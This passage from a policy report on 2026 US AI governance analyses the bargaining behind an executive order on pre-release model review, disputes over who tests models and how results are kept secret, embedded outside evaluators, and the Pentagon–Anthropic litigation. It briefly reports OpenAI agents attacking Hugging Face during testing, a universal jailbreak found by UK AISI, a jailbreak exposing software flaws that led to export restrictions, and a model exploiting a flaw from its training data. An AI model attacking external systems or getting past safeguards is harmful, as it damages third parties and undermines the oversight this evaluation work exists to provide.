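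The law firm Jones Walker argued that cutting the review by two-thirds would be a real concession if the review meaningfully improved safety, and that the administration made the cut because it thought the review window hurt competitiveness. In the example, though, cutting the review time by two-thirds loses only about a quarter of the findings, so a government that took the review seriously could have made the same cut.

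The dates are harder to explain with the single-actor model. Something would have had to make delay look two and a half times as harmful within twelve days, but the arguments about China and innovation were familiar long before 21 May. Trump may have heard them applied to this order for the first time that week, but then the explanation depends on who reached him and when, which the model leaves out. The model is better at explaining what stayed the same. Just Security attributes both the order and earlier Trump policies to the same preference for broad presidential discretion and deals with powerful companies over formal rules. That preference could explain why the system is voluntary, secret and open-ended in both versions, but it does not explain the 30 days.

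In the organisational-process model, the number of days should reflect what agencies could already do. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent period in which labs released six models in three months. At that pace, a 90-day window would leave about six models under review at any time, and a 30-day window about two. If the NSA or the Commerce Department's testing centre could handle only two or three at once, the shorter window would suit them. Routine could also explain why so little of the text changed, since staff with a few days to rescue an order will reuse the draft they have. The choice of 30 days could itself be a drafting habit, because the order already gave agencies 30 days for five other tasks.

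The model does not explain the cancellation. The officials had bypassed the routine that normally brings out objections before an order reaches the president. No published account includes an agency's estimate of how long a test takes, so the point about capacity is still a guess.

The bargaining model best fits the choice of 30 days. The drafters wanted 90 days, industry officials asked for 14, and the order ended up at 30. Sacks reportedly secured that figure, while the Journal credits Wiles and Bessent with getting Trump to sign at all. A veto-player analysis suggests why the bargaining might have stopped there. If Sacks's side most wanted 14 days and saw no order as equivalent to a window of zero, it would have preferred anything up to 28 days to no order. Thirty days would then be close to the most that Wiles and Bessent could get. This assumes that 14 days was a sincere preference and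 not an opening bid, and Sacks himself might have preferred no window at all.

However, only Trump had a veto, not Sacks, and Trump may simply have been persuaded that 90 days was too long. Officials and executives who can call the president do not need to bargain with anyone else. The bargaining among his staff also fits Kohl's finding that bureaucratic politics flourishes when presidents pay little attention to an issue. Trump's staff negotiated for months, and he seems to have engaged with the details only at the end.

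Bargaining best explains the change from 90 days to 30 on the present evidence, but a few documents could overturn that conclusion. The most useful would be the dated drafts from 21 May to 2 June, with a note of who first wrote "30". If the number came from an NSA memo on testing times, that would support the organisational-process model. If Trump asked for estimates of the cost of delay and chose 30 after reading them, that would support the single-actor model. Evidence that Sacks dropped his objections in return for 30 days would confirm a bargain.

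### How Biden's order was different

President Joe Biden's administration began with voluntary commitments, including outside testing of models, which seven companies announced at the White House in July 2023. Biden signed an executive order on AI that October, after months of work coordinated by his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies report safety test results for the largest models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026).

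Trump's drafters also had the companies' agreement, according to the official quoted by The Daily Beast, but only in private. A chief executive who had publicly promised to take part would have found it harder to work against the order later. Biden had also backed the policy in public well before he signed it, so his staff were less likely to discover at the signing that he disliked it.

Biden's order was stricter in requiring companies to report their results, but Trump's goes further in having participating labs hand over the model itself. Biden's order came out of a more orderly process, but that did not make it more durable. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the next president could revoke Trump's order just as quickly.

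### The stalled regulator and the Super Intelligence Force

In the summer, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed that AI companies fund a body that would set standards for them. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Officials drafted an executive order to create such a body, but the order stalled in August, as The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported.

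Many executives liked the idea, but Zuckerberg, Musk and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told Trump in separate conversations that they did not. According to the Journal, they worried about who would be chosen to run the body and thought it might concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their objection had some merit, because a regulator that depends on money from the leading labs could write rules that suit those labs. The three men were also protecting their own companies. The evidence for the executives' influence is stronger here than in May, because nobody has disputed the timing of the conversations.

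The summer's events also partly tested the three models. In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which made officials more afraid of AI getting out of control, while the main people in the White House stayed the same. If the White House were a single actor that cared about this danger, it should have tightened its policy. Instead the most ambitious proposal failed, much as the bargaining model would predict while Trump was still listening to the same people. The test is imperfect because a single actor that cared mostly about staying ahead of China might have done the same. The July attack also happened while OpenAI was testing its models, so a review just before release would not have prevented it.

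Officials complained to AI executives that they could not build a consensus while chief executives kept calling Trump directly. Some officials had also looked into whether Sacks stood to profit from blocking regulation. His firm owns stakes in SpaceX and many AI start-ups, though government ethics rules had required it to sell some of its AI holdings. The fact that officials looked into this shows how far trust had broken down, but it doesn't show that Sacks acted for money, and he had held the same views on regulation throughout.

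On 4 October, a few days after the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton is a lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, and he had run the intelligence services for only two months, according to the Financial Express article *Who is Jay Clayton?* The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role, so its report is due around 1 February 2027, counting from the announcement.

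The Force includes people from every camp. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* lists Michael as one of three vice chairs; Hegseth, Bessent, Wiles and Vance among the members; and Sacks as an outside participant. Including them all could help officials settle their differences before an order reaches Trump, which they failed to do in May. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the Force will also consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, whereas the drafters of the May order had dealt mainly with companies.

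However, the Force's instructions already limit what it can recommend. It is to review how the government learns of hacks and other incidents, and to recommend improvements under existing legal powers. Officials told the Journal that it would leave most risk management to industry. Compulsory licensing would probably need a new law, which would put it outside the task. Whoever wrote the instructions therefore used agenda control, whatever the members conclude. The Force can also continue beyond 120 days or pass its work to an agency, so the deadline may not produce a decision.

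Cairncross left in November, and the White House also changed its chief of staff, so two of the three officials who had done most to rescue the June order no longer held the posts they had used to do so. If policy depends mainly on bargaining, it should now drift towards Sacks's position, unless their successors are equally worried and persuasive. If the government behaves more like a single actor, these changes should matter little. Clayton's report will provide early evidence of which explanation fits better.

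### Who should test the models?

The officials who disagreed about how long the government should test a model also disagreed about which part of the government should do it. In May, the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, announced agreements with three companies. Days later, someone told its staff, without explanation, to take the web page down, a source told Axios. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes a "knife fight" between Commerce, the intelligence agencies and officials who sided with industry.

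The June order favoured the intelligence agencies. The NSA's director decides which models the system covers, using classified tests. Commerce helps to design the system, but the order does not name Commerce's testing centre. One of Politico's sources said industry officials had asked for the intelligence agencies to lead. The labs would have had a practical reason to prefer them, since secretive agencies are less likely to publish unflattering results.

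In *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, Görgen (2026) objects that these agencies exist to protect the United States, not the users of a product, and that the public cannot easily see or challenge what they find. The NSA might also want to use the flaws a model discovers. But it has far more experience with real cyberattacks than Commerce, and can compare a model's abilities with methods it cannot discuss outside government. These advantages apply mostly to cybersecurity, so they are a weaker reason for the NSA to lead on biological weapons or on models that evade human control.

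CAISSI has too little money to compete for the whole job. If labs kept releasing six models every three months, its $10 million annual budget would come to about $400,000 per model, even if it did nothing else. Its leadership has also been unsettled. Chris Fall was holding technical meetings for the centre in June, while Lutnick negotiated abroad, but by November it had no permanent director. Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) reported that by September Commerce was also at odds with the White House's science and technology office.

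The centre's staff now reportedly answer informally to a White House office, and there are good arguments for the White House's growing control. The White House can order agencies in different departments to work together, which Commerce cannot do. It could also stop Commerce and the NSA from giving a lab contradictory instructions. A warning about a dangerous model would reach the president's advisers without first going through Lutnick's office.

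The arguments against it are about independence and stability. White House officials negotiate with the labs, and some labs' executives give large sums to the president's causes. Testers who report to those officials may hesitate to deliver bad news about a favoured company. An informal arrangement makes this worse, because staff answer to two sets of bosses and outsiders cannot tell which bosses changed or buried a finding. The White House also loses people quickly. Cairncross, whom Lutnick had reportedly invited to help manage the centre, left within weeks of that report.

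Closer supervision could solve the coordination problem, but it would not fund more testers or make the centre permanent in law. Congress could do both. It could also require the centre to send its findings to more than one office, so that no single official could keep a warning from the rest of the government.

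## What do classification and confidentiality do to these decisions?

CAISI used to publish its findings and the NSA works mostly in secret, so the choice of tester also affects how many people learn the results. Classification is one of several things that stop outsiders from seeing how officials and labs make decisions.

### Five kinds of secrecy

Suppose the NSA finds that a new model can break into a power company's network. Officials would probably classify the test, on the grounds that releasing it would harm national security. If an official then wrote a memo recommending a response, the government could withhold it under the deliberative-process privilege, which protects frank advice. The model's design is a trade secret, valuable because competitors do not have it. The lab's agreement with its testers probably limits what they can say. If the lab asks its lawyers whether it is liable,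 attorney–client privilege covers the conversation.

| Kind | What it covers | Who can see it | How it can become public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified information | Information whose release, officials judge, would harm national security | People with a clearance and a need to know; some members and staff of Congress | The agency or the president declassifies it |
| Deliberative-process privilege | Officials' drafts and advice before a decision | The officials involved | The agency releases it, or a court finds a greater need for it |
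| Trade secret | Valuable information that a company takes steps to protect | Employees and partners under contract; some regulators | The company publishes it, or someone works it out independently |
| Confidential testing agreement | Whatever the contract lists, sometimes including results | The lab and the tester | The contract allows it, or the lab consents |
| Lawyer–client privilege | Requests for legal advice, and the replies | The company and its lawyers | The company waives the privilege, or a court finds that it sought help with a crime |

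Lawyer–client privilege protects conversations but not the facts discussed in them. A lab can keep its lawyers' advice about a break-in private, but it cannot use the privilege to avoid telling a court whether the break-in happened.

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, but agencies can refuse to release classified information, internal advice and companies' trade secrets. Anyone can ask the NSA for records, but it can withhold nearly everything about its work, so Görgen overstates only slightly in describing the intelligence agencies as exempt from such requests. The act does not cover private companies. It also gives agencies no authority to withhold records from Congress, so a committee can demand documents that a journalist could not get.

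### Classified tests under the June order

The June 2026 order gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) 60 days to design a classified test of models' cyber abilities. They had to consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department. The NSA's director has the final say on how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", the kind the government wants to see early.

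A lab can ask whether a model it is still developing is covered. Under the White House text, agencies share their assessments with labs "as appropriate", so a lab could learn that its model is covered without learning the score, the questions or the threshold. Agencies have a good reason to hide the questions, because a lab that knew them could train a model to pass. The case for hiding the threshold is weaker, since a lab that does not know it cannot plan for a review or argue that the NSA has made a mistake. The order gives nobody a right they can enforce in court, but a dissatisfied lab can decline to take part without penalty, as Tech Times points out.

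The administration had finished the voluntary framework by 3 August, close to its deadline, and planned to discuss it with companies the next day. A White House official confirmed this in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* but gave no details of the framework's contents. The public therefore learned that a procedure existed, but not who would see the results or what would happen if the NSA and a lab disagreed.

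The White House published the main text of President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI, which assigned tasks to named agencies, but put more sensitive matters, such as countering adversaries' use of AI, in a classified annex. The memorandum told the NSA to develop classified tests of cyber abilities. It also made the AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, the labs' main point of contact and put it in charge of unclassified testing for several dangers. Trump's order kept the classified testing but did not give the civilian centre a comparable role.

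The case for secret testing is strongest for nuclear weapons. Under American law, information about their design is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person produces it, so a lab's staff cannot easily judge whether a model's answers are dangerous. From 2024 Anthropic let the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American nuclear arsenal, test its Claude models in a classified setting. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that the company could use without a clearance. Anthropic built a filter from the list and reported in August 2025 that the filter distinguished worrying questions from harmless ones with about 96% accuracy in early tests. The public could not see the government's tests but got a safeguard based on them. In cybersecurity, secret testing excludes more people who could help, because many of the experts work outside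 government and much of what they know is public.

### What secrecy protects

Details of a successful attack help anyone who wants to repeat it. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of request. Publishing it before OpenAI had a fix would have let criminals use it. Test questions also lose their value if a model has seen them in training. The model Astra, for example, solved one task using a flaw from its training data.

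Labs let outsiders see more if they can control what becomes public. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning for its first Frontier Risk Report. Each company got a private report and decided which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose, but none had editorial control. The four companies probably would not all have agreed if METR had been free to publish everything.

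Officials may also need privacy to make concessions, as Kennedy did when he offered to remove the Jupiter missiles.

### What it costs

Secrecy reduces the number of people who can find a mistake. Suppose each reviewer has a 20% chance of noticing a particular flaw in a test. Three reviewers with clearances would all miss it about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), while 20 reviewers would all miss it about 1% of the time. Real reviewers tend to miss the same things, so adding more helps less than this. People with unusual backgrounds would therefore help the most, but they may also be less likely to have clearances.

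The investigation of the Hugging Face attack had too few reviewers. METR and Redwood had three people and six days at OpenAI's offices, and they received fuller records only on their last visit. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered much worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident.

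The German sociologist Max Weber argued a century ago that bureaucracies keep their knowledge secret to increase their power. If only one agency knows how a model performed, it can decide whom to tell, and officials elsewhere will find it hard to challenge its advice. This is a form of agenda control, and it works even if everyone at the agency is honest.

Outsiders also cannot tell whether a report is being withheld for security or for political reasons. In October 2024, about 40 researchers at an event run by NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems. NIST never published the report. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* relays claims by people familiar with the matter that officials withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. Someone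 who knew only that the report was unpublished might have assumed that NIST was protecting the companies from attack.

### Why did CAISSI stop publishing?

In 2025, CAISSI, then called CAISI, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. These figures are useful to a company choosing a model but of little use to an attacker. They also suited the administration, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that "American AI dominates".

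In June 2026, about a week after Trump signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the order into effect. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* attributes this to people familiar with the matter. CAISI kept testing models for the government but had still not resumed publication in November.

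Caution does not explain such a broad halt well, since the DeepSeek report had shown that CAISI could publish results without helping attackers. The original reason for the halt has also become less convincing since the administration finished its framework in August. If officials meant the halt as a favour to the labs, OpenAI did not want it, since the company lobbied to preserve CAISI's power.

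A contest over who controls testing fits the evidence better. Some officials thought that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over evaluations, and that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The centre's public reports also gave it a reputation of its own, which would have helped it in such a contest. But this account comes from unnamed sources, some of whom were relaying complaints against Cairncross. His departure in November allows a partial test. If his successor lets the centre publish again, the halt probably had more to do with him than with any danger in the reports.

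Members of Congress began asking about the halt in August. A letter from individual members does not compel an answer, and a committee usually needs the majority party's support to issue a subpoena. In 2026 the president's party held the majority. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre from the Associated Press, whose story ABC News carried in November.

The halt makes it hard to judge the centre's work. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses that UK AISI had found but none from CAISI. CAISI may have found nothing new, or it may have reported its findings privately. Outsiders cannot tell which, including the members of Congress who vote on its budget.

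### Secrecy inside labs

Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports with redactions, for example of training methods and the names of some partners. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research, is more heavily redacted. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Withholding that information improves safety if a faster race is dangerous, but it also protects Anthropic's business, and a reader cannot tell which reason mattered more. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and opinions from more experts would help most with evidence of that kind.

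Labs also keep secrets from their own staff. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that while OpenAI was developing its o1 model, employees could discuss it in shared offices only with colleagues on the project. Such rules make theft harder, but they can also prevent safety researchers outside a restricted team from learning about an experiment and objecting to it.

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. People who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and the agreement barred signers from mentioning it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later described the unapproved Bing test in India, refused to sign. After Vox reported on the terms, OpenAI dropped them, released former employees from their promises and said it had never taken back anyone's shares. Altman said he had not known about the threat to take shares back, but Vox then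 published company documents with his signature that allowed OpenAI to do so.

Former employees can now give their opinions, but they must still protect confidential information. They can say that a launch was reckless but can't publish the test results that would show it.

### What opens the record

Lawsuits such as Musk's against Altman have revealed the most about individual people. But the testimony in that case came at least two years after the events, and Musk, a billionaire, could afford to sue. California's suit against OpenAI concerns much more recent incidents, and the state's attorney general can demand internal documents. The public may not see all of those documents, because a judge can seal trade secrets and a settlement could end the case before trial.

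Hearings are faster, but legislators have to know what to ask. Australian legislators could question OpenAI in October about the Medicare portal because the company had already disclosed the intrusion. Most members of Congress cannot discuss classified tests in public, though the intelligence committees can discuss them in closed sessions.

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A lab may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act. Large labs must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. In the EU, general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

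California's list of protected recipients does not include journalists or outside evaluators, so an employee who wants the law's protection would be safer writing to the attorney general than talking to an evaluator. Two of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October blame their firing on their contact with evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), though OpenAI disputes this.

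External reviewers can point out bad reasoning publicly without revealing the confidential information behind it. In March METR (2026) published its review of a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 after reading an unredacted version. In May METR (2026) concluded that part of another Anthropic report, on automated research, did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR thought the sample and the questions were too weak to show much about the overall risk. Readers of the public report could have raised some of these objections, but they could not have known whether the withheld material answered them.

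### Are the embedded evaluators in place?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. He said they should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. But as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this description did not fit all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

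Anthropic has since kept much of its promise with one evaluator. By 15 October, six people from METR had laptops, desks and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR published its first assessment under the arrangement three weeks later. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

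OpenAI announced its pilots on 16 November.

| Lab | Evaluator | Position in autumn 2026 | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | In place; first assessment published 5 November | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report | Needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Named in September; some terms unsettled in October | Accenture has other business with Anthropic |
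| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Four-month pilot | Needs OpenAI's confirmation to publish some of what staff say |
| OpenAI | METR | Agreed to study one large training run; a second study is under discussion | Narrower than METR proposed |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Six-week pilot on OpenAI's alignment tests | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Agreed to examine models' internal workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

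OpenAI's assessors have less access than METR has at Anthropic. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two groups seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's team must tell OpenAI before having a serious conversation with anyone who approaches them and is not on the company's approved list. An employee with a complaint would have to assume that managers would hear about it. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

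The pilots could still produce findings that embarrass OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what limited its work. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise sets out the conditions Transluce's staff will work under.

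The evaluators also have reasons to be careful, because the labs choose them and can decline to invite them back. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on Hugging Face, but admitted that the risk of deterring labs from inviting outsiders had influenced some of what they wrote and redacted in the report. Payment and business ties can add to the pressure. Anthropic will pay for Faculty's work, and already runs a joint business group with Faculty's parent company, Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had asked labs not to choose assessors with other significant business ties to them.

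None of the four OpenAI projects is designed to check whether the company follows its own safety procedures, as thezvi points out. A second Transluce study would come closest, since it would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. Both sides hope to run it for about eight weeks in early 2027.

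## How do labs and governments bargain with each other?

American labs mostly choose which outside evaluators to admit, so officials who want more access usually have to bargain for it. The labs have the models, the people who understand them and most of the information about what the models can do, and they can refuse or delay answering a request. Governments can offer contracts and approval that reassures customers and the public. They can also restrict exports, open investigations and change the law on who pays when a model causes harm. Each side's strength depends on what it could do without a deal, so it helps a lab to have many customers and a government to have several suppliers.

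### Two-level games

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game. A negotiator has to agree terms with the other side and get their own side to accept them. Putnam called the agreements that a side's constituents would accept that side's win-set. A deal is possible only if the two win-sets overlap, much as Tsebelis's veto players can change a policy only if they all prefer the change.

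In an invented example, a lab's chief executive would personally give the government 40 days with a model before release, and the official negotiating for the government would settle for 10. The lab's investors will tolerate at most 20 days, and the official's superiors insist on at least 15, so the two negotiators can agree on anything from 15 to 20 days. If the investors lower their limit to 12, no deal is possible, even though the negotiators could agree if the decision were theirs alone. But a strict limit can help a negotiator. If the chief executive convinces the official that the investors will refuse anything above 16 days, the official has to accept 15 or 16 to get a deal.

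Putnam's main example was the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise. In each country, a faction already wanted that policy but was too weak to win until foreign pressure helped it. Putnam also distinguished negotiators who break their word on purpose from those whose own side won't carry out the deal, which he called involuntary defection. The cancelled signing in May 2026 fits the description of involuntary defection, since officials had settled the order's text with the companies before Trump refused to sign it.

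Putnam was thinking of governments that need their parliament's approval. A lab's staff and investors do not vote on its contracts, but staff can quit and investors can sell their shares, and a president can at any time reject what his officials have negotiated. This makes it harder to predict what each side would accept.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms allowed military users to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

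That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill autonomously, and that surveillance laws had not anticipated what AI could do. The Pentagon held that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military decisions. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest account of the dispute. Judge Rita Lin had both sides' emails when she wrote it.

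At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to protect military systems from sabotage and spying. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The first threat implied that Claude was a danger, while the second implied that it was essential. Despite this contradiction, the threats were consistent as bargaining moves because both gave Anthropic more to lose by refusing.

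Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. The threat to Anthropic's other business was much larger than the value of the contract. The company estimated that the measures together could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

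On 2 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei, wrote a memo calling Anthropic a hostile company and an unacceptable threat. Two days later he emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." Lin concluded that the government had pursued two courses at once. She thought it plausible that officials would have made a quiet deal after punishing Anthropic in public.

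A single actor could have planned this, using the punishment to get better terms. But it also looks like a two-level game in which earlier commitments had left both negotiators less able to compromise. In January Hegseth had ordered that all the Pentagon's AI contracts include the clause, and in February he wrote that the Pentagon's position "will never waver". Anthropic had said that giving in would contradict its founding purpose. Either commitment might have won concessions if the other side had not made one too. Messages between Hegseth and Michael from early March would help show whether Michael was carrying out a plan or trying to rescue a deal.

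### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
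| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| The Pentagon's failure to follow required procedures | Harmful | Harmless |
| Position in late November | Permanently blocked | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

The government first argued that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. It dropped that claim after Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and then argued that Anthropic could build unwanted behaviour into a future version. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas worried at the May hearing that the model "might not work in ways the government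 wants it to work".

Katsas later wrote the majority opinion. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority thought Hegseth's fear was reasonable even if Anthropic meant no harm. The majority cited an occasion when Claude had refused to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin had given that incident little weight because the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the appeals court's decision because she thought the law required malicious intent.

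The differences between the two laws explain much of the split, but the courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Lin pointed out that nobody in the government had raised a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public, and that Michael listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons in his memo. But Hegseth's ultimatum was about a contract term, and he might have been just as angry with a supplier that refused privately. Lin's explanation fits the boycott better, because stopping a contractor from using Claude in unrelated work does nothing to protect military systems. The appeals court had to consider only the narrower exclusion from Pentagon contracts, which is easier to defend on security grounds.

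On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 18 November, the government opposed the request, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts, but it cannot stop contractors from using Claude for other customers.

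If the ruling stands, any lab that wants to limit military use of its models must weigh the risk that the Pentagon will also exclude it from other companies' defence work. Supporters of the Pentagon think this is proper. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

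Anthropic kept some leverage because it had a model officials wanted. In April it briefed several agencies on Mythos, and Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. The NSA had reportedly begun using the model. By then Lin had temporarily blocked the ban Trump had announced in February, so agencies were free to deal with the company again.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

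On Friday, 12 June 2026, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the two models it had released that week, Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Lutnick used the department's authority over exports to bar all foreign nationals from the models, wherever they were, including those employed by Anthropic. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 21*, adds that Anthropic would need a licence to export the models or transfer them within the United States. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

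The dispute was about a jailbreak that exposed flaws in software. Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, had reportedly demonstrated it to the White House. David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to Trump, said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks said the government then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and would lift them once Anthropic made the fix. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was minor, and that the user had only asked Fable to read some code and point out its flaws, which other companies' models would also do. Bailey (2026), in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, supports part of this defence, noting that weaker models with the same vulnerability had been on sale since October 2025.

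Anthropic's defence does not fully address the government's concern, because a more capable model may find more serious flaws than a weaker one when given the same prompt. But if that was the government's reason, it needed to show how much more Fable could do than weaker models, and it published no such comparison. Officials also suspected that a group linked to China had used the jailbreak. Anthropic said the White House had never raised China with the company.

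The letter changed what would happen if the two sides failed to agree. Anthropic had been able to keep selling Fable while it argued with officials, but now it lost sales every day the talks continued. The government was also under pressure, because foreign customers had lost access without warning, which gave them a new reason to look for suppliers outside the United States. Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington, and both sides said they wanted to settle the matter.

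The government had lifted the restrictions by 13 July. OpenAI had also held back its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request, and officials cleared those a few days after Anthropic's. Bailey noted that the government had still issued no official notice explaining why it had acted or stopped, so it is unclear whether Anthropic changed its safeguards, the government accepted that the jailbreak was minor, or the two sides traded something else. If Sacks's account is right, a fix came before the restrictions ended, and a dated record of changes to Fable's safeguards would test this.

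The episode also makes it harder to treat the administration as a single actor. Sacks had fought to keep licensing out of the June order but soon defended a licence requirement for one company. He may have seen the requirement as an emergency measure for a specific flaw. Dean Ball, who had worked in the administration, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

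### The September accord

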